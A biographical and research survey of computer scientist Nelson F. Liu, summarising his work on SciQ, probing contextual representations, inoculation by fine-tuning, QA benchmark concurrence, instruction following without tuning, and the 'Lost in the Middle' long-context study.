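# Nelson F. Liu: Career and Research on Language Models

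## Education, mentors, employers and honors

Nelson F. Liu is a computer scientist who studies language models, neural networks that learn to predict words in text and are used to write, answer questions or supply features to other systems. His best-known paper is probably *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, on how well language models use information in long inputs. A 2023 audit of the citations in AI search engines also drew press attention. Two 2019 papers date back to his undergraduate years, one on the linguistic knowledge in a model's internal vectors and the other on why models fail at deliberately hard datasets. He studied at the University of Washington and then earned a PhD at Stanford. A July 2026 copy of his homepage lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

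### Washington and the Allen Institute for AI

Liu began working with Noah Smith, a professor of natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), in fall 2015. He was still working with Smith in 2018, when the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, profiled Liu. At the time, Liu was majoring in computer science, statistics and linguistics. He now lists degrees in computer science and linguistics.

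Liu's first project, in 2016–17, drew on linguistics. He built models of sound symbolism, the tendency of certain sounds to go with certain meanings. In a 2018 paper with Smith and Gina-Anne Levow, he studied phonesthemes, clusters of sounds that recur in words of related meaning, such as "gl-" in "glow" and "gleam".

He also interned at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. There he joined Project Aristo, an attempt to build software that can answer school science exams. The AI2 researcher Matt Gardner co-wrote six of the papers on Liu's publication list, as many as Smith did.

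The earliest of the six, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017), addressed a shortage of science exam questions for training neural networks. The best entry in a recent competition on eighth-grade questions had scored only 60%. Members of the public could be paid to write more questions, but most people are not science teachers, and implausible wrong answers make a multiple-choice question trivial. Welbl, Liu and Gardner therefore divided the task between two workers. The first saw three plain declarative paragraphs that a filter had picked from 28 textbooks, chose one, and wrote a question and its answer. The second added three wrong answers, with suggestions from a classifier trained on real exams to tell plausible wrong answers from random expressions.

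The project produced SciQ, a dataset of 13,679 questions, for $10,415. People could not tell the new questions from real ones, and adding SciQ to the existing training questions raised accuracy on real fourth- and eighth-grade exams. On SciQ's own multiple-choice questions, though, the neural models of the day did no better than simple systems that retrieved documents relevant to a question. Welbl and colleagues took this as a sign that neural methods still had trouble with training sets of tens of thousands of examples, rather than hundreds of thousands.

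Liu also contributed to software at AI2. *AllenNLP* (Gardner, Grus and colleagues, 2018), which he wrote with eight co-authors, describes an open-source library for language research. Research code at the time tended to hide the important choices among implementation details, so other groups found it easier to rewrite a model than to extend it. In AllenNLP, a configuration file names the parts of a model, so a researcher can replace one type of network with another by editing that file, without changing the code, and then measure the effect.

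The library also included working implementations of published models. Its model for predicting whether one sentence follows from another reached 86.4% accuracy on a standard dataset, about 2% better than most public versions of the same model. Gardner and colleagues attributed the gain to ELMo, a set of word representations produced by pretraining. Pretraining is the initial, large-scale training of a model on general text, before it is adapted to a task, and most of Liu's later work is on pretrained models.

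#### What an LSTM learns from language

*LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (Liu, Levy and colleagues, 2018), the first of his papers with Smith to win a prize, tested whether language helps a network learn a task unrelated to language. Liu and his colleagues trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one token (roughly, one word) at a time and carry a running state forward, to name the token in the middle of their input. They varied the training data from pure noise to real newspaper text, but always tested on random sequences of the 100 rarest words, so that a network could not score well by guessing common ones.

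A network with 50 hidden units, the components that hold its running state, could handle much longer inputs if its training data resembled language:

| Training sequences | Longest input at which the network learned the task |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally frequent | 10 tokens |
| Words of real text, in shuffled order | 20 tokens |
| Real text in shuffled chunks of 5 or 10 words | 40 tokens |
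| Real text in shuffled chunks of 50 words | 60 tokens |
| Real text | 160 tokens |

Larger networks widened the gap. With 100 units, an LSTM trained on real text recalled the middle token of a 300-token input, the longest that Liu and colleagues tried. An LSTM trained on equally frequent random words could not get past 10 tokens, even with 800 units. Given enough units, LSTMs trained on every other kind of data, including shuffled words, also reached 300 tokens. Grammar and meaning therefore help, but a large enough network can learn the task from the uneven frequencies of real words alone.

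The network did this by counting. A linear regression predicted the current position in the input almost perfectly from the network's internal state (R² = 0.998). Individual units behaved like counters, with activity that rose steadily up to the target token and then dropped to nearly zero.

It is less clear why language should help. With equally frequent random words, the network can reduce its error only by solving the task outright, and it never learns what the task is. With real text, it can make partial progress more easily, for example by predicting frequent words, and this may keep it learning until it truly memorizes. The training curves fit this account, since accuracy on ordinary text rose well before accuracy on the rare words did. But the authors offered it as a hypothesis and left the question open.

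#### Quoref

By 2019 the dominant approach had become fine-tuning, in which researchers train a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They compared the results on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with scoring rules. Models were doing very well on the main reading benchmarks, but Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, suspected that those benchmarks tested too little. Few of the questions required coreference resolution, which means working out who or what a later "she", "it" or "the bird" refers to. One Quoref passage, for example, describes the Byzantine sport of tzykanion and mentions some lines later that Emperor Basil I excelled at "it". The question is which sport he excelled at.

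Workers who write such questions easily give away the answer in the wording. To prevent this, the team ran BERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the earlier reading benchmark SQuAD, in the background as workers wrote. (Percy Liang, later Liu's doctoral adviser, co-created SQuAD.) Workers could submit a question only if the model got it wrong. They produced more than 24,000 questions on about 4,700 Wikipedia paragraphs. The team examined a sample of 100 questions and judged that 78 required resolving a coreference.

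The best system of 2019 scored 70.5 on F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Dasigi and colleagues estimated the human score at 93.4 from their own answers to 400 questions, so it reflects people who knew the task unusually well. Part of the machine score probably came from the shortcut of choosing the first or most frequent name in the paragraph. That name was the correct answer to 51% of the questions that BERT got right after training on Quoref, but only 12% of those it got wrong.

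The version of BERT used to screen questions as they were written would have scored zero on Quoref, because any question it answered correctly was rejected. After training on Quoref, the same model scored 66.4. Some of its failure, then, came from the limits of its earlier training data, a possibility that Liu was examining more generally that year with Smith and Roy Schwartz.

### Stanford and industry

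In a 2019 article, the Allen School described Liu's aims as making language systems easier to interpret and better at generalizing beyond their training data. These aims fit the work of his adviser, Percy Liang. A profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI lists robustness and interpretability among Liang's past subjects and rigorous benchmarking as a current one. Liang also directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. He coauthored five papers on Liu's list, all from 2023 and 2024, including *Lost in the Middle* and the search-engine audit.

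Liu was in the fourth year of his PhD in May 2023 and the fifth in April 2024, and he had finished by July 2026. His homepage does not give a completion date. His interests became more practical during the degree, and by 2024 he said he was interested in useful systems, especially for people looking for information. He also continued to work in linguistics, writing two papers in 2021 with Nathan Schneider of Georgetown University on how to label the meanings of words and expressions.

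Between and during his degrees, Liu worked at several other laboratories. The earliest was the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, where he worked before mid-2018 on machine translation for languages with little training text. He also spent time at Google Research and at Samaya AI, a start-up, before April 2024, but gives no more exact dates for either. *Anchor Prediction*, a 2023 preprint on automatically refining internet links, came from his work at Google. His coauthors, Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova, were two of the four creators of BERT.

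In 2018, Liu was planning an academic career in research and teaching, but he went to OpenAI instead. His homepage does not list the date he joined.

### Honors

Most of Liu's undergraduate awards were for specific research projects. A Mary Gates Research Scholarship (2016–17) supported his work on sound symbolism. A Washington Research Foundation Fellowship (2017–18) supported his study of the limits of recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, and he held the fellowship again the following year. AI2 gave him an internal prize for his work on Project Aristo.

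The Goldwater Scholarship is awarded to American sophomores and juniors more for their promise as researchers in mathematics, engineering or the natural sciences than for finished work. The 2018 scholars were chosen from 1,280 nominees, according to the University of Washington's *Three UW undergrads earn competitive Goldwater scholarships*.

In 2019 the Computing Research Association, which covers North American universities, named Liu a finalist for its Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Awards. The Allen School linked the honor to his research on what recurrent networks can and cannot do with language. At Stanford he held a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship.

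Two of Liu's papers won best-paper awards at the Workshop on Representation Learning for NLP (RepL4NLP), which concerns the internal representations that models build of text. The LSTM paper won in 2018. A paper by Zhengxuan Wu, Liu and Christopher Potts on how far pretrained models can transfer their learning from one domain to another won in 2022.

### Public statements on AI

In May 2023 Liu spoke to two outlets about his audit of generative search engines, which retrieve web pages and then have a language model write an answer with footnotes. He discussed whether people can trust those answers, but not governance or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). These interviews seem to be the closest he has come to taking a public position on the risks of AI.

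He thought the products were not ready. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), he called a source for every statement "the bare minimum I need" to begin trusting them, and compared them to Wikipedia, which people once viewed with suspicion. He added that he now almost never checks Wikipedia's sources himself. This admission is awkward for his argument, because citations that readers don't open protect them only if someone else has checked them.

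Liu explained in Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test* (2023) why chat-based search engines worried him more than conventional ones. When a conventional search goes wrong, it usually turns up nothing relevant, and the user can see that. A chat system replies to nearly everything, and in the audit the replies that seemed most helpful often had the weakest support. Liu thought this had the potential "to actively mislead folks".

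Liu suggested that search engines at least show the ordinary list of results beneath the generated answer, as the search company Neeva already did, so that people could check it. He expected language models themselves to be hard to fix. But he told Stanford HAI that he had "learned not to bet against progress in new technology," and he thought technical work could solve the problems of search if researchers made trustworthiness a common goal.

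## Experiments that train models: probes, fine-tuning and benchmark comparisons

In five of his main papers, Liu and his coauthors trained models, or small additions to them, under different conditions and compared the results. They wanted to know what a model has learned and whether success on one dataset carries over to another.

### What a word's vector contains

By 2019, the best language systems used pretrained models such as ELMo and BERT, which compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each word from the sentence around it. Earlier systems gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Systems built on contextual vectors did much better, but it was unclear what information the vectors contained. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*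 using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test what information can be read from them.

A probe for parts of speech works like this:

1. Freeze the pretrained model, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run sentences through the model and save the vector that one of its layers produces for each word.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "noun", from that vector alone. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest total.
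4. Test the classifier on new sentences, then repeat the experiment with GloVe, a set of fixed vectors.

Because a linear classifier can learn only simple relationships, a high score suggests that the information was already easy to extract from the vector. The improvement over GloVe shows how much the context added.

Liu and colleagues applied seventeen such tasks to six models. Some tasks concerned single words: their part of speech, the sense of a preposition, or whether an event in the sentence really happened. Others involved marking stretches of text, such as names, grammatical errors or the items joined by "and". The rest concerned pairs of words, such as whether one depends grammatically on the other or whether both refer to the same person.

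The linear probes did surprisingly well. On the ten scores the team could compare with published results, probes on the larger version of BERT averaged 85.07, against 59.94 for GloVe. The best earlier systems without pretraining averaged 83.44, and many of those had been carefully designed for a single task. The BERT probes scored 79.17 against the earlier systems' 66.89 on identifying the role of a preposition, but 84.44 against 91.38 on recognizing names.

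A score may be low because the vector lacks the information, or because the information is there in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues tried two larger probes, with nearly equal numbers of parameters, on ELMo. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that still read only one word's vector. The other was an LSTM, which could also learn to use the vectors of other words in the sentence.

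On detecting grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.37, the MLP 47.45 and the LSTM 48.90. The two larger probes did about equally well, so the linear probe scored low mainly because it was too weak. In great-grandparent prediction, the probe must name the type of phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's grammatical tree. On this task the LSTM also clearly beat the MLP, with a score of 84.96 against 78.80, while the linear probe scored 67.50. Some of the necessary information was evidently missing from the word's own vector, and the LSTM had to get it from the other words.

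#### Layers and pretraining tasks

Each layer of a model produces its own vectors, so the team could also compare layers. In the versions of ELMo built from LSTMs, the first layer was the most useful across tasks. In transformers, the architecture of BERT and later language models, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the layers that specialize most in predicting words might lose more general information, because a vector has limited room and pretraining rewards a model only for word prediction. They tested the idea by training a new word predictor on each layer of the ELMo models. In the LSTMs, higher layers were better for predicting neighboring words and worse for the probing tasks. The transformer's top layer was also the best at word prediction, but its middle layers showed no steady trend. The team therefore doubted a popular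 account in which higher layers exist to represent meaning. Some facts about meaning may appear there simply because they help predict words.

The last experiment compared pretraining on bidirectional language modeling with pretraining on eleven tasks that used human-made grammatical labels. The team trained the same ELMo architecture on the same text each time, changing only the task, and tested the resulting vectors on nine target tasks. When the probes could draw on a mixture of all layers, language modeling averaged 66.49, only slightly above the best labeled task's 66.07. For a particular target task, pretraining on a closely related labeled task often worked better.

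The amount of text mattered far more. When pretrained on 800 million tokens of news, ELMo averaged 79.05 with its first layer. Language modeling needs no human labels, so researchers can apply it to that much text, and this advantage seems much larger than any benefit specific to predicting words.

#### Does a probe measure the model or itself?

The main objection to probing is that a probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task from its own training examples. A high score would then be little evidence about the vectors. A few months after Liu's paper, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorizing which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's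 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Their results for parts of speech in ELMo were:

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The MLP tagged parts of speech no better than the linear probe, but it could memorize almost anything, which supports Liu's choice of linear probes. Memorizing words also can't easily explain the 25-point lead that contextual vectors had over GloVe in his comparison, because a GloVe vector identifies its word too. However, contextual vectors are longer, which gives the probe more parameters. The larger probes he used to diagnose failures are more open to the objection that a probe can learn the task itself, and the jump in error detection may be partly due to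 what the MLP learned.

The control task also makes the finding about layers look doubtful for parts of speech, though it still looks sound for grammatical links between words. On parts of speech, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy, but its second layer gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer, which is closer to the input, may simply make it easier to identify the word, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. For grammatical links, the first layer was ahead by 5.2 points in accuracy and was also slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2) with the simplest probe.

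Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses the information. Yonatan Belinkov, one of Liu's coauthors on the 2019 paper, made this a central criticism in his review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). He explained that researchers train the probe after the model and ignore the task that the model was built to do. The probe can therefore reveal a correlation between the vectors and, say, grammatical number, but not whether number affects the model's predictions. To learn that, researchers have to change the vectors and observe the output. Belinkov described one such experiment, by Elazar and colleagues, in which deleting a property that probes could read easily did not always make word prediction much worse.

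Belinkov concluded that probes can support relative claims, such as that one set of vectors makes a property easier to extract than another. Most of the findings in Liu's paper are of this kind. His linear probes largely address the worry about memorization. They can't show that a model uses the information in its vectors, but the paper mostly claims only that the vectors encode it.

Research on newer models has given more concrete evidence of the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to reconstruct the grammatical trees of sentences from the vectors of 32 open-weight models. They also tested whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across the models, probe accuracy did not significantly predict the overall score on the grammar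 test. Two of the three probes did predict how well models handled the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. But a control probe trained on no grammar at all predicted a different grammar score, so Agarwal and colleagues distrusted the agreement result.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found the same gap within single models. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer noun. On sentences of this type, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the right paraphrase 58.3% of the time, while a linear probe identified the right person from the model's vectors every time. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the perfect score is inflated because there were only 24 such sentences and the team reported the best result over many layers and combinations of vectors.

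Researchers still use linear probes with control tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied them to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes easily identified grammatical endings, such as plural or past tense, at almost every depth, with selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. They also easily identified the base form of a word in early layers, but with selectivity close to zero, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two results.

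### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu's other main paper of 2019 concerned challenge datasets, which researchers build to make successful models fail. A failure might expose a limit of the model or only a gap in its training data, as was partly the case with BERT on Quoref. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a simple way to tell which, by fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the challenge dataset and then measuring it again on both the original test and the challenge.

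If the model now does well on both datasets, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, this kind of model has trouble learning something that the challenge tests. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because a shortcut that works on the challenge data fails elsewhere.

The team tried this on six challenges. Five tested natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The sixth was a version of the SQuAD reading benchmark.

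| Challenge | What makes it hard | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closed, original score kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
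| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Gap closed, original score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the passage | Gap partly closed, original score fell |

For word overlap and negation, ESIM, one of the two inference models, closed more than 90% of the gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training set. The challenges had therefore revealed an omission that was easy to repair, though the repair may have been narrow. The test examples contained the same added phrase as the fine-tuning examples, so a model could pass by learning to ignore that phrase while still relying too much on overlapping words elsewhere.

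The gap on spelling errors was harder to close. It remained even when Liu and colleagues built a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter, which might have helped it recognize misspellings. The result on the length challenge was less dramatic because ESIM had lost only 2.5% on it.

The numerical challenge shows why the original score matters. ESIM closed the whole gap with only 100 examples, so it more likely learned patterns in the dataset than arithmetic. The hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and 95% of these were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules of this sort correctly labeled more than 80% of the dataset. A model that has learned such rules does worse on ordinary sentences.

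Something similar probably happened with SQuAD. A reading model called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap after 400 examples, but lost accuracy on the original questions. The misleading sentence always came at the end of the passage, so the model could learn to ignore the end even when it contained the answer.

The paper acknowledges a limitation of the method. If nearly all the examples in a challenge dataset have the same label, fine-tuning just teaches the model to give that label, and the result does little to explain why the model failed at first.

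### Do improvements carry over to other benchmarks?

Researchers developed many question-answering methods on SQuAD, and might have spent years finding tricks that worked only there. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested for this using 32 benchmarks and 20 modeling approaches from 2016 to 2020. They trained and tested each approach separately on each benchmark. This compared the methods, but didn't test whether a model trained on SQuAD can answer another dataset's questions, which it often can't.

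Two benchmarks have high "concurrence" if they rank the approaches in a similar order. The team measured this mainly with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of approaches that both benchmarks put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.8 means the benchmarks agree on 171 pairs and disagree on 19. Liu and colleagues treated values above 0.8 as high.

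Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, and ten of the fifteen pairs exceeded 0.8. Tau was 0.92 between SQuAD and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000 barely changed the ranking, which suggests that researchers could have used a much cheaper dataset to guide their work about as well.

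The exception was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks about a simulated toy world. Most approaches either solved a bAbI task almost perfectly or did little better than chance, so the scores could not reproduce the finer ranking on SQuAD. Artificial text alone did not cause this mismatch. The team generated one benchmark from passages of random words, in which the model had to match a garbled phrase to its source. This benchmark ranked the older, non-pretrained approaches much as SQuAD did, but pretraining did not help on it. A second artificial benchmark, built from a database of facts, required the model to recognize alternative names and relations between concepts. It agreed with SQuAD on both pretrained and non-pretrained approaches.

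This was good news for a field that had concentrated on a few leaderboards. However, all 20 approaches had originally been tested on SQuAD, and the sample left out any method that researchers had abandoned because it did badly there, even if it would have done well on other benchmarks.

### Learning from fewer examples

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used 14 datasets to test a related hope, that models which need fewer training examples would also be more robust, meaning they would keep more of their performance on data from a different source. This is plausible because a model that has seen few examples has had less chance to pick up the quirks of one dataset.

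A fair comparison requires models with equal scores on familiar data, because a model that does better on familiar data usually does better on unfamiliar data too. The team trained each model on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results to estimate, for any given score on familiar data, how many examples the model needed to reach that score and how well it then did on unfamiliar data.

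They tried three ways of reducing the number of examples needed. All three worked, but the effect on average robustness depended on the task:

| Change | Language inference | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt | Better, with few examples | Better, with few examples | Not tested |
| Using a larger model | About the same | Better | About the same |
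| Pretraining on more text | Better | Better | About the same |

The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Some results also went against the average trend. When the team trained models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on full reviews, larger models were less robust, because they improved on the sentences but not on the full reviews. Liu and colleagues concluded that no general method for training models with fewer examples was likely to make them robust in every setting. Their models were versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, apart from one larger model tested without fine-tuning, so the exact pattern may not hold for current systems.

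### Following instructions without training to do so

A language model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a text rather than follow the instructions in it. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may produce a request for a cake recipe. The usual remedy is instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that much less than this is enough to make a model follow instructions.

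They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 1,030 responses with the instructions removed. Another language model then judged answers from this model and from the untuned model against those of a normally instruction-tuned version. The untuned model won 2.4% of its comparisons and the model tuned only on responses won 43.3%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The tuning data did not pair responses with instructions, so the model must have learned that connection in pretraining. A further test supported this. Even before any tuning, Llama-2 gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). But the untuned model gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

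The training responses didn't even have to suit general instructions. Llama-2 won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions after fine-tuning only on poems, and 23.7% after fine-tuning only on school math problems. These models gave more or less normal answers when asked about the names of US states. The exception was a model tuned on records of chess games, which answered nearly everything with chess moves and won 2.1% of comparisons.

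To find out how small a change would be enough, the team wrote three rules by hand and did no training. The rules steadily raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition, and made 15 particular words or symbols more or less likely. At each step, the program multiplied the model's probability for every possible next token by the probability from the rules, then rescaled the products to add up to one. The combined system won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered that figure to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

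These win rates are far from equality, and some of the answers were poor. Llama-2's pretraining data might also have included instructions and responses, which would make the results less surprising. The team therefore repeated the tuning experiments on OLMo, a model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and got similar results. OLMo's win rate was 43.7% after tuning on responses alone, compared with 4.7% before tuning.

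A model fine-tuned for one narrow job may well answer unrelated requests, as a general chatbot would, even if the company that fine-tuned it expects it to do only that job. Hewitt and colleagues advised developers to give such a model the same safety tests as a general chatbot before releasing it.

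## Controlled changes to prompts: the "Lost in the Middle" study

By 2023, some language models could accept 100,000 tokens of input, up from earlier limits that were often 512 to 2,048. The input context is all the text given to a model for one answer, and the context window is its maximum length. Generative search engines depended on long context windows because they put the web pages they retrieve into the input context, but a model may not use all of a long text it accepts.

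*Lost in the Middle*, which Liu wrote partly during his internship at Samaya AI, mostly tested models that had already been trained. Liu and his colleagues changed one thing in the prompt at a time and measured the effect on accuracy.

### The document test

In the paper's example, the model receives a series of short Wikipedia passages and the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. One passage, from "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The others, from articles such as "Scientist" and "Norwegian Americans", are distractors, which seem relevant but don't contain the answer. The researchers can move the Röntgen passage earlier or later in the series, or add more distractors, without changing the correct answer.

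The study used 2,655 real Google queries. For each one, a retrieval system picked the most relevant passages that lacked the answer, so the distractors were hard to dismiss. Each prompt held 10, 20 or 30 passages, with a total length of about 1,500 to 4,400 tokens. An output counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

The results for 20 documents, in percent correct, were:

| Model | No documents | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right document |
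|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

Accuracy tends to follow a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer is near the start or end of the prompt and lowest when it is in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped 22 percentage points when the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth, leaving it less accurate than when it had no documents. With 30 documents, the accuracy of the version with a longer context window fell as low as 50.5%.

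The other three models always scored higher with documents than without them, and their accuracy depended less on where the answer appeared. Claude-1.3 and MPT varied by less than five points, while LongChat was mainly more accurate when the answer was near the start. The deep U-shaped curve that made the paper famous comes largely from GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 was more accurate overall but also did worst when the answer was in the middle, though the team could afford to test it on only 500 questions.

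A larger context window did not improve scores. The versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens scored almost identically on the same prompts, as did the two versions of Claude-1.3.

Adding documents lowered accuracy most when the answer was near the middle. The longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.9% with 10 documents and 73.4% with 30 when the answer was in the first document, but its score fell from 61.0% to 50.9% when the answer was near the middle. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reported a small rerun with 40 questions and one model, which also found little change between 10 and 30 documents when the answer came first.

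The models might have expected search results in order of relevance, which is how the distractors were arranged, so Liu and his coauthors shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the relevant document was at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shaped curve remained. It also appeared when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which are much easier to rule out.

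### Looking up random identifiers

Answering a question from documents takes several skills, and a model may be able to answer without them. The second test requires little more than finding and copying text. The model receives a list of pairs, each made of two long random identifiers. Given the first identifier in one pair (the key), it must return the second (the value). The lists held 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 examples at each length.

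Both versions of Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect at every length. Most of the other models were less accurate on the longer lists, usually when the requested key was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. When the key was near the start of a 140-pair list, LongChat tended to write code for looking up the value instead of giving it.

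Claude could copy an identifier from anywhere in the prompt, so a position effect wasn't inevitable even in a model of that period. It still lost a few points on questions when the relevant document was in the middle, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

### Four possible causes

Liu and colleagues then looked for an explanation, in what they called preliminary investigations.

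Liu and his co-authors first examined how a model's architecture affects its use of the input. Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder model processes the whole input in both directions before generating output. On inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens, the encoder-decoder model Flan-UL2 had a gap of only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the relevant information. On longer inputs, it also did worse when that information was in the middle. Processing the input in both directions may help, but Flan-UL2 also differed from the other models in its training.

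A decoder-only model is also at a disadvantage in these tests because the question comes last, so it processes the documents before the question. When the team put the question both before and after the data, the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6% in the worst case to a perfect score on the 300-pair lists, but the curves for documents barely changed. Having the key first makes an exact match easy to find, but having the question first seems to help much less when the model has to choose among 20 plausible passages.

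"Lost in the Middle" also tested whether instruction tuning caused the U-shaped curve, since the training examples used for tuning often put the instruction at the start. MPT-30B had the curve both before and after tuning, and tuning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to around 4.

The effect of position also varied with model size. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version favored only the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favored both the beginning and the end. This might explain why earlier researchers, who worked with much smaller models, had found only a preference for text near the end.

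These experiments show that the position of the relevant information affects accuracy, because the team changed it and held the rest of the prompt fixed. Comparing models can't establish the reason, since two models rarely differ in only one respect, and outsiders could not inspect GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude. Each question also had a short factual answer in one passage, so the results are weak evidence of how well models summarize a report or combine evidence from many pages.

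### Retrieving more documents

In practice, a retrieval system may return several documents that contain the answer, or none. To test these conditions, the team gave models the top-ranked documents for each query and varied the number. Going from 20 documents to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the larger set contained the answer more often. The longer inputs also cost more and took longer to process.

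The paper suggested moving the most relevant documents toward the start of the prompt, or retrieving fewer documents. Reordering may help only a little. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a later finding that position bias matters little in practical retrieval, where it also affects distracting passages at the edges of the prompt.

Liu and his coauthors also proposed that developers who claim a model uses long inputs robustly should show that its accuracy differs little between the best and worst positions of the relevant information. A model that did equally badly at every position would meet this standard, so it needs to be paired with a measure of overall accuracy. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position. It also replaces the original scoring rule with a language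 model as judge, because a long answer has more chances to include an accepted phrase.

### Training against the effect

An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, suspected that ordinary training teaches models to neglect the middle of a long context. The next word in a text usually depends on nearby words, and a chatbot's instructions usually come first, so a model gets little practice using important facts in between.

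To train a model to use information anywhere in a long input, they joined short snippets of about 128 tokens into inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and had GPT-4-Turbo write questions about one or more snippets placed at random. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 1.4 million of these long examples, plus some shorter ones, to produce FILM-7B. On three retrieval tests with 32,000-token inputs, the average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9, and the gap across positions shrank from 56.2 points to 13.9, compared with 32.1 for GPT-4-Turbo. Scores also rose on questions about real books and scripts, but by much less (from 23.5 to 26.9 on one such benchmark).

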